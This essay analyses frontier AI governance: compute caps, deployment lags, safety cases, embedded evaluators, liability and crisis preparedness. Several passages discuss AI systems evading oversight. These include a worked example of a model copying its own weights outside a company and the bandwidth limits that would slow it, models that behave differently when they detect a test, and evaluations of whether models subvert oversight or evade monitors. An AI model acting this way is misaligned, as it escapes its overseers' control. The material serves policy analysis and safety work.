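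Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, is more doubtful about caps. He catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing power developers had needed to invent each one. For the improvements that needed a lot of computing power, the amount doubled every year, but he thought caps alone were unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. The two findings may be compatible, because an idea can take little computing power to invent but a lot to test in a large model. A cap set at a fixed percentage of a company's computing power also becomes less strict as the company grows. Once its total computing power has quadrupled, 15 per cent of it is almost as much as 64 per cent was at the start.

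To check that companies stay within the cap, Larsen and Dean would have each one log every job on its chips, including the hours it took, the person responsible, and the code and data involved. People and AI systems would sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In the longer version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) recommend publishing these figures in a form that carries real legal penalties for misreporting.

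A company could still hide experiments on outside computers or describe capability research as safety work. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not withstand such attempts, but think further measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of the company's total computing power, a company with a 15 per cent allowance could secretly use 21 per cent.

In August, Lifland and colleagues had proposed setting minimums instead of a maximum. A company might have to use 70 per cent of its computing power for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. It would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research, so if it did capability research there, it would be giving its discoveries to competitors. Auditors would therefore not have to make the difficult judgement of whether the research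 was really about safety, but published safety work may make competitors' models more capable too.

Supporters of pacing disagree about which mechanism to try first. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, prefers restrictions on the internal use of new models. In reply, elifland and romeo say they think compute caps are about as good as lags, or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect over the long term.

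### Is the extra time useful?

A slowdown makes AI models safer only if researchers can put the extra time to use. Amodei writes that calls to slow down in 2023 made little sense to him because nobody could say what they would do with the time. Models then were hardly capable of deception or cyberattacks, and he compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The incidents of 2026 showed that current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so his case for slowing down now is considerably stronger than the case in 2023.

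An economic model suggests that the safety work may matter more than the delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the main version, moving some computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. If the chance starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14. Capability research stays on schedule in both cases, and the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

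These results depend on how much each extra unit of safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. They are still a reason to ask what a company does during a delay, and they suggest that Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people to safety work may matter more than its 14-day wait.

Meanwhile, methods keep improving and unused discoveries pile up. OpenAI's proposed limit on prediction error has the same weakness. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman therefore argues that companies should limit AI research as well as the models they train. His first choice is a compute cap and his second is a deployment lag, since both slow the discovery of new methods. A 14-day wait slows discovery only slightly.

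### Rivals and competition law

The usual objection to slowing down is that China would not. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) replies that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a few months' lead in research. A slowdown might shrink that lead, but the United States would still have the chips to run more AI researchers and experiments if it had to speed up again. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

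This is a good reply as long as export controls keep working. The advantage would be smaller if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate. The advantage also does not help one American company against another. Anthropic, for example, has no ninefold advantage over OpenAI that would let it wait alone without worrying.

An agreement among American companies would solve that problem but might break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without considering the companies' reasons. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could count as an agreement to limit output.

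Even if a court did consider the reasons, it might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed. A company that lost in court could have to pay three times the damages.

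A company that waits on its own runs little legal risk because it has made no agreement. A joint waiting period is less clearly a limit on output than a joint pause, since companies could keep selling their newest models, but it would still delay later products. Felstead's simplest solution is for Congress to require the restraint, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Amodei also acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support.

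### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, an American scholar of political communication, objects to letting the industry design the limits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is probably sincere, but notes that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. Karpf expects the company to revise its promises when they get in its way, a reasonable fear given the changes to its scaling policy.

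Karpf also doubts that evaluators can restrain a company that has invited them in. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf answers that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He expects that evaluators paid much less than the staff around them would eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001.

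Amodei's November essay addresses part of the criticism Karpf made in September. Amodei now asks Congress to require outside evaluators and a speed limit. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, which states could exceed, and should not weaken companies' liability for harm. Such a law would let the government enforce the pace. Until Congress passes one, Anthropic decides how long to wait and which of its models the wait applies to. A law based closely on Amodei's outline would still reflect one company's idea of a tolerable speed, so Karpf's objection would be much weaker only if lawmakers were willing to depart from that outline.

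### The lines that remain

Limiting the pace of development avoids the need to define which ability is catastrophic, but it requires drawing other lines. For a waiting period, someone has to decide how much better a model must be to count as a new frontier model. A compute cap requires separating capability research from other work, which is difficult because some research improves both safety and capabilities. Teaching models to follow instructions, for example, made them both safer and much more useful. Larsen and Dean count such work as capability research, though they admit that the category is hard to define precisely.

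The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, considers the term "pacing" vague. It would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that exceeded a threshold would have an incentive to move resources to safety research or to customers. This is an if-then commitment applied to research activities, and it would face many of the same difficulties as the companies' capability thresholds.

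A lag based only on a model's age comes closest to avoiding the need to test capability. If models less than nine months old may not do AI research, an inspector needs to know when a model finished training but not what it can do. But the rule would exclude a small new model even if it were weaker than one the company already uses. A company might also keep retraining an old model and claim it was still the same model. Allowing any model no more capable than those of nine months ago would deal with both cases, but would require a test of capability.

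Some mistakes about these lines do less harm than mistakes about a ban. If regulators wrongly class an ordinary model as a frontier model, the company can't use it to help with research for a few weeks or months, but can still sell it during that time. Regulators can therefore include doubtful cases without doing much harm. Leaving out a dangerous model is more serious, because the model can start work on its successor immediately.

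A fixed wait also ends on schedule, even if the company has learned nothing reassuring about the model. The agency in Amodei's proposal could extend the wait, but it would first have to judge whether that model was safe enough to help build the next one.

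## Can developers be made to show that each system is safe?

A stricter rule than a fixed wait would hold a system back until its developer had shown that it was safe. Regulators would then judge the developer's case and would not need a complete list of dangerous abilities, which nobody knows how to write.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it is in Anthropic's zone of ambiguity. A model in that zone can be sold if a regulator has to prove it dangerous, but not if the developer has to prove it safe.

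American drug law moved in two steps from allowing sales by default to requiring approval first. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. A law passed the next year made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could start selling after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept a sedative called thalidomide off the market by repeatedly asking for more evidence. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and also required companies to show that their drugs worked.

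A medicine can count as safe even if it hurts people. Chemotherapy makes people very ill, but the FDA approves it because untreated cancer is worse. Comparing these harms avoids much of Sunstein's objection to the strong precautionary principle, because the regulator also considers what happens to patients who go without the drug.

### What drug companies and nuclear engineers know

A drug company tests a new medicine on a few dozen people, then on a few hundred, and often on several thousand. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the company can be 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than 1 in 1,000. The tablets on sale are the same as those in the trial, and harm usually appears in one patient at a time, so doctors can stop prescribing the drug. Trials still miss rare or delayed harms. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before its maker withdrew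 it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

Engineers can't melt down thousands of nuclear reactors to test their safety, so they calculate the risk. Jackson and colleagues trace the method to the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which combined fault trees with event trees. An event tree starts from a failure and follows what happens next. For example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment building then fails one time in ten, radiation escapes about once in a million years. The figures come partly from records of how often pumps and valves fail, and engineers use physics to predict how the fuel will heat up.

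AI developers have no comparable failure records and no theory that predicts what a model will do. Their products also change after approval, when customers add tools. Some models can tell a test from ordinary use and may behave differently in each, whereas a drug has the same effect whether or not it is being tested. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that new abilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

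This is a serious weakness, but safety cases became popular partly because some kinds of system vary too much for a single set of rules. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a British inquiry recommended that each operator write a safety case for its own platform, because platforms differ so much. AI models and the ways people use them differ too.

### Building a safety case

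Suppose a company wants to use a new model as a programming agent on its internal computers for three months. Its managers fear that the model will copy its own weights to a computer outside the company.

The *claim* has to specify the system, the setting, the period and the harm, because "the model is safe" is too vague to check. Here, the claim is that the model, with its present tools, will not place a working copy of its weights outside the company during those three months.

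The next part is the *argument*, which explains why the claim should be true. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several lines of argument. The usual ones are that the model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, and that the model can be trusted not to try.

To show that a model cannot steal its own weights, testers might tell it to try in a copy of the company's network with the safeguards switched off. If it fails in all 300 attempts, they can be 95 per cent confident that it would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. But a rate just below 1 per cent could still mean almost 100 thefts in 10,000 attempts. The testers also need to show that the model failed at an early step, or that the test was easier than the real task.

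Part of the evidence for the safeguards could be arithmetic. If the weights take up a terabyte and the agent can send only 2 gigabytes a day out of the network, sending out a full copy would take 500 days. Even a copy compressed to a quarter of the size would take 125 days, which is longer than the trial. This calculation assumes that the real network matches its diagram, which it did not in the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

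The hardest safety argument to support is that a system can be trusted. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive AI, examine an argument of this kind. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert oversight, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The second claim is weaker if a model behaves well because it has noticed that it is being tested.

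Finally, the company lists the *remaining doubts* and says why it considers them tolerable. This part is easy to neglect, since the people who write the case usually want to go ahead.

Now suppose the next model steals the weights in 60 of the 300 attempts. The company can no longer argue that the model is unable to steal them, and better testing cannot change that, because the model has the ability. The company must rely entirely on safeguards and trust, which are harder to test. This has begun to happen with real models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name, says that the company's best task-based tests for automated research no longer distinguish between its models, and that the company rated this risk "low" with noticeably less confidence than before.

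Having several lines of argument also helps less than it seems to, because they can fail together. A model capable enough to steal its weights is also more likely to find a gap in the network and to recognise a test. If each of the three arguments had a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong one time in a million if their failures were independent, but one time in 100 if they always failed together.

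### What published cases have concluded

Anthropic has published the most detailed documents of this kind. In 2025 it released a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and that this would also hold for some future models. METR saw both the public and the unredacted drafts.

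Anthropic wrote a similar report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the company generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved the report in places. METR was more critical of the argument about automated research in Anthropic's wider Risk Report that month.

The 186-page August report raised two of Anthropic's four risk ratings, though neither went above "low". The rating for misaligned behaviour in high-stakes work rose from "very low" to "low". The rating for known chemical and biological weapons rose after the discovery of a gap that had been in the company's classifiers for eleven months. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap when it made its earlier assessment, which therefore relied on protection that was partly missing.

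METR accepted the August report's "low" rating for automated research but objected to the public statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that describing the speedup as "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR therefore accepted a reassuring conclusion more than once while finding fault with the argument for it. This is better than a wrong conclusion, but it means readers are relying on METR's general judgement as well as the written case. If the next model is more dangerous, a weak argument may lead to the same reassuring conclusion, and a reviewer may not know enough to correct it.

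The reports also tend to arrive late. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August document described the situation as of 15 July, which he considers a long gap at the current pace. OpenAI thinks companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, but it has so far published only initial guidelines for what the documents should contain.

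### Who checks the argument?

Outside testers have often seen only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. A dangerous model might do its worst damage inside the company, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover everywhere staff use the model.

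An *embedded evaluator*, who works inside the company with access like an employee's, can examine all of this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR had arrived at Anthropic by October 2026, with company equipment and desks. METR will publish its results, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic used a similar right in November's assessment of research speed, though METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that there had been redactions.

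Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The same announcement says there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in their trusting the technology.

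In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic at all. Gyges notes that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR shares a building with some AI company staff, and has disclosed that some of its own staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts valuable free use of their models. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

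METR has published criticism of Anthropic, which is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. Gyges also shares Karpf's worry about authority. That worry is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Apollo's team of six will work there for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

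The White House has asked companies for outside checks without making them compulsory. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, the Accord sets out four layers of control:

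- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, in training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

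It also leaves "independent" undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was checking, or define the assessment so narrowly that it missed the main risks. Desai's company sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap she describes is real.

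Government evaluators could fill that gap if people trusted them. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration plans to share its method of vetting new models only with a select group of companies. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the government's AI safety centre, supposedly an independent division of the Commerce Department, had begun reporting informally to the White House. Keeping some tests secret may be reasonable, since a developer could train a model to pass them. But if officials keep the whole method secret and answer to politicians, outsiders cannot tell whether a favourable verdict reflects the evidence.

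### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, mostly require developers to disclose what they do. The EU's code of practice comes closer to requiring a safety case. It is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
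|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with over 10^26 operations | Much the same | Models presumed to pose systemic risk, generally above 10^25 operations |
| Main document | A published safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same | A safety framework, and a report to the EU's AI Office on why each model's risks are acceptable |
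| Outside testing | Optional, but the developer must say how far it used it | Much the same | Normally required, with exceptions |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

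New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a bill that would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

The European approach reverses only part of the burden of proof. A developer has to argue that the risk is acceptable by criteria it proposes itself, but unlike a drug company, it doesn't have to wait for an official to agree. Jackson and colleagues note that the code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and that experts have not agreed on what the state of the art is. The AI Office can still challenge a weak argument, and the Act lets the European Commission restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

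### Paying for harm afterwards

Under liability law, courts judge a company's conduct after an accident, usually by applying what Kaplow calls a standard. No one has to write a rule for the danger in advance, and the company, which knows the most about its product, decides which precautions are worth the money.

Making companies pay for the damage they cause works well for harm that money can repair. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that an AI agent will destroy a customer's records and cause $10 million of damage. A company that expects to pay for the damage faces an expected cost of $100,000, so it has a financial reason to spend $50,000 on a safeguard that prevents the accident. If the accident happens anyway, the company compensates the customer.

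Liability works badly when the harm is greater than the company can pay for. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and its developer could pay at most $500 billion before going bankrupt. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $500 million. The developer would therefore have no financial reason to spend $2 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though it would prevent $10 billion of expected harm. If a catastrophe killed most people, there might also be no courts left to enforce liability.

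Compulsory insurance can help with mid-sized harms, which would bankrupt the company but which an insurer can cover. The insurer can also charge less if the company takes precautions. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes to base a price on. Private cover can also be too small for the largest accidents, as it is in nuclear power. American reactor operators buy insurance and share a common fund, which together provide about $16 billion for an accident. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion.

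The American law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to make companies pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, courts should add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took. If a release has a probability p of causing an uninsurable harm H, and a probability q of leading to a near miss that reaches court, the extra damages should be

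D = pH / q

Suppose the harm from a catastrophe, H, is $10 trillion, its probability, p, is 1 in 10,000, and the probability of a near miss, q, is 1 in 10. The expected harm is $1 billion, so a near miss should cost the company $10 billion in punitive damages. The company's expected payment is then $1 billion, equal to the risk it imposes on others. Weil would also require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities, so that the damages can be paid.

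The Hugging Face incident is the sort of case Weil has in mind, because the damage was modest and the behaviour was alarming. But a court would have to estimate p, the number that developers and regulators cannot agree on. With p at 1 in a million, the damages in the example fall to $100 million, and with p at 1 in 100 they rise to $1 trillion. Existing law is also an obstacle, because in 2003 the US Supreme Court suggested that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for the actual harm. If the near miss had caused $10 million of damage, Weil's award would be a thousand times as large, so his proposal would probably need new law. The proposal would also do nothing about a danger that produced no near misses, and it would give companies a strong motive to hide the near misses they had.

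Even so, the proposal would give developers a reason to avoid catastrophic risks that ordinary liability largely fails to address. Mowshowitz reports with approval that Amodei wants both regulation and liability and thinks that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. That combination makes sense, because regulators can act before a disaster and courts can deal with carelessness that no regulator foresaw.

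### Confident and wrong

The main objection to safety cases is that people can write a persuasive one for an unsafe system. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. In the official review, Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left around 40 per cent of the hazards unresolved, and an outside adviser had raised no effective objection. Haddon-Cave found that nearly everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years.

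The Nimrod's engineers understood fuel pipes and hot air ducts far better than anyone understands a large AI model. With poorly understood risks, the chance that the argument itself is mistaken can therefore matter more than the risk it calculates. Let r be the risk if the argument is sound, f the chance that it is flawed, and s the risk if it is flawed. The total is

(1 − f)r + fs

Suppose a developer calculates a risk of 1 in a million. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the argument behind that figure, and a flaw would mean a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the calculated risk, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw, so making the calculation more precise would hardly help.

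Developers can do more about f. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents and suggested calling them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for danger. A company could also pay a second team to argue that the system is unsafe, and publish both arguments. It could give each case an expiry date, and withdraw the system if one of the assumptions failed. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers suggests that somebody should routinely check whether each safeguard in the case still works.

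These measures reduce the doubt but cannot remove it, so somebody must decide how much is tolerable. Under Anthropic's policy, the company decides. Koessler and colleagues would have regulators decide how much risk is acceptable, which is more defensible when the people who would be harmed have no share in the profits. But a regulator that allowed a total risk of 1 in 100,000 could approve the developer's case above only if it believed the chance of a serious flaw was below about 1 in 11,000. Nobody has reviewed enough AI safety cases to justify that belief. If the regulator allowed 1 in 1,000, it could approve the case today, but it would have to explain to the public why that was safe enough.

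## Can society prepare for dangers it cannot specify?

Regulators will sometimes approve a system that turns out to be dangerous, so people also need ways to limit the damage. Governments usually prepare by predicting dangers, ranking them by likelihood and harm, and planning for those at the top of the list. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, describe how this failed in Britain. An influenza pandemic topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not account for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as COVID-19.

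Another way to plan under deep uncertainty is to choose measures that do tolerably well in many possible futures, watch for signs of which future is arriving, and agree beforehand when to change course. Suppose a coastal region can do nothing, build a high dike now, or build a low dike on foundations wide enough for it to be raised later. The table gives invented figures for the total cost of each choice, including flood damage, in billions of euros.

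| Choice | If the sea rises a little | If it rises a lot | Most the region could overspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| High dike now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Low dike, raised if necessary | 4 | 12 | 4 |

The low dike is never the cheapest choice, but it costs at most €4 billion more than the cheapest. The planners can work this out without knowing how likely a large rise is. But like any list of dangers, the table leaves out whatever nobody has thought of.

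### Dutch flood planning

Much of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging's *Zeespiegelstijging en Nederland* (2026), the final report of a six-year government research programme, puts the rise by 2100 at a few decimetres to more than a metre and concludes that waiting for certainty is pointless.

The researchers therefore studied water levels instead of dates. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Afronding Kennisprogramma zeespiegelstijging* (2026), a letter from the minister to parliament, lists what happens at each level. From a rise of about 0.4 metres, the Netherlands will eventually have to pump out all the water that now drains into the sea by gravity at IJmuiden, near Amsterdam. The same will happen at 0.8 to 1 metre at the Afsluitdijk, the dam that separates the country's largest lake from the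 sea. From 0.6 metres, the storm surge barriers will close more often, which disrupts shipping. These levels still apply if scientists revise their climate forecasts and the expected dates change.

Officials have to decide before the sea reaches these levels, because building takes time. Suppose new pumps for IJmuiden take 15 years to plan and build. Officials must then decide by the time the sea has risen 34 centimetres if it is rising by 4 millimetres a year, or 25 centimetres if it is rising by 10 millimetres a year.

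A Signal Group of experts watches for changes that might call for a decision and advises the government every year. Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt*, describe what the experts track and why. These are some of the main signals:

| Signal | Decision it informs |
|---|---|
| Global and local sea-level rise | When to strengthen dikes and add more sand to the coast |
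| How often the storm surge barriers close | Whether to let the water rise higher before closing them, which would require higher dikes behind them |
| Winter days when the largest lake cannot drain into the sea | When to add pumps at the Afsluitdijk |
| Average summer flow of the rivers | Whether to store more fresh water |
| The yearly shortage of rain | Whether to enlarge the channels that bring in fresh water |

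A false alarm from experts wastes money, and a missed warning leaves too little time to build defenses. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest requiring stronger evidence for more expensive responses, so a weak signal may justify research, while a major dike usually requires a strong signal. Anthropic took a similar approach when it gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards without proof that the model needed them.

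The Dutch system has worked reasonably well. The Delta Programme's *The approach* says that a warning from the Signal Group that the sea might be rising faster led the minister to start the research programme in 2019. DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the official in charge recommended new pumps at IJmuiden and said that preparations to replace the barrier near Rotterdam should start now. He also wanted to double spending on water, to at least 2 per cent of national income, but the government has yet to find the money.

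The agreed points are looser in practice than in theory. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that the Signal Group looked for trends rather than setting fixed values that would trigger a decision. The experts also can't force ministers to act on a warning.

### What a government would need in an AI crisis

Mengesha and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI. They ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises, without estimating how likely each one is. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers, somebody would have to notice, an agency would have to take charge, and officials would need the legal power to make the computers' owner switch them off.

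They began with four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, a dangerous concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only familiar stories, they varied each kind using three yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. A less varied American list from the 2000s skewed the government's preparations because 12 of its 15 planning scenarios involved terrorism.

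They then listed 65 abilities a government might need, each pairing an action with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power". The list includes detecting an incident, verifying what happened, cutting off a system, repairing the damage and coordinating with other countries. For each scenario, they asked whether the ability would help, whether anything could replace it, what harm using it might do, and whether a competent government could improvise it in time.

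So far they have rated only 13 of the 65, and all but one would usually require preparation before the crisis. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control, 57 per cent for concentration of power, 38 per cent for biology and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. Governments already have health agencies and cybersecurity centres, but they have little built for an AI system nobody can control.

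Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 abilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had a 90 per cent chance of having each one ready, and these chances were independent, it would have only a 28 per cent chance of having all 12 ready (0.9^12). Filling a few gaps might therefore achieve very little in those scenarios.

Mobilising the responsible institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the priorities a government might choose. This is encouraging because a government could start on both without settling where the danger begins, and the Magdeburg experiments showed that uncertainty about thresholds can prevent agreement. But these measures seldom decide the outcome. When Mengesha and colleagues counted only measures that would change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of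 scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for cutting off AI systems already in use.

The figures are rough. The team rated the abilities itself, at most twice each, and calls the results illustrative. The method also includes no rule for when a government should start paying for an ability. Still, two of the team's recommendations are cheap and hard to object to. Governments should name a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and check which contacts at AI companies and allied regulators they could rely on. In the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, officials had to build such networks during the emergency.

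### Speeding up the defences

Preparation also includes inventing better defences. Bostrom calls this *differential technological development*, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that the delays may require coordination that is difficult to achieve. Speeding up defences is easier because a country can pay for vaccine research whatever its rivals do.

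It is not always clear what counts as a defence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) favours protective technologies but warns that a military power might attack first if it expected its rivals' new defences to remove its advantage. Vaccines and software patches carry much less of this risk than missile shields.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposed the term *adaptation buffer* for the time defenders have between an ability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. Although the best models keep getting more expensive to train, the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls. A level that costs $100 million to reach at first would cost less than $500,000 three years later if the cost fell sixfold a year. Attackers may get access sooner, because they can download a capable model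 as soon as any developer publishes its weights.

Toner was replying to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed keeping dangerous models away from malicious users through controls on chips, model weights and use. She thinks doing this indefinitely would require ever more intrusive surveillance and still fail. But she supports short delays, since they lengthen the buffer, and better forecasts, since they let defenders start earlier.

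### Software: a few months' warning

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview was extremely good at finding software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to companies and to maintainers of widely used free software so that they could repair their programs first. The model soon became the first to complete the UK institute's full practice attack.

Some defenders used the time well, including Mozilla, which repaired 271 flaws in its Firefox browser that it had found with the model's help (Open Source For You, *IBM Joins Project Glasswing Amid 10,000+ Flaw Discovery*). Others could not keep up. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 free software projects and knew of only 97 repairs, about 6 per cent, according to company figures quoted in Openwall (2026). Many of the reports were probably only weeks old, but Anthropic said that the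 bottleneck was people's capacity to check reports and make repairs (quoted in skybrian, 2026, *Project Glasswing*).

The effort grew quickly. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July monthly update and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to install patches. By mid-November, more than 100,000 flaws had been disclosed that year, over twice the total for 2025. In October, *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) found widespread changes but very uneven progress.

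Attackers had caught up in some respects by the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes how one person used a few hundred AI agents to attack a program that manages printers, four days after its flaws became public. The agents ran on a cheap model with public weights and broke into their first victim within four hours of starting. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools.

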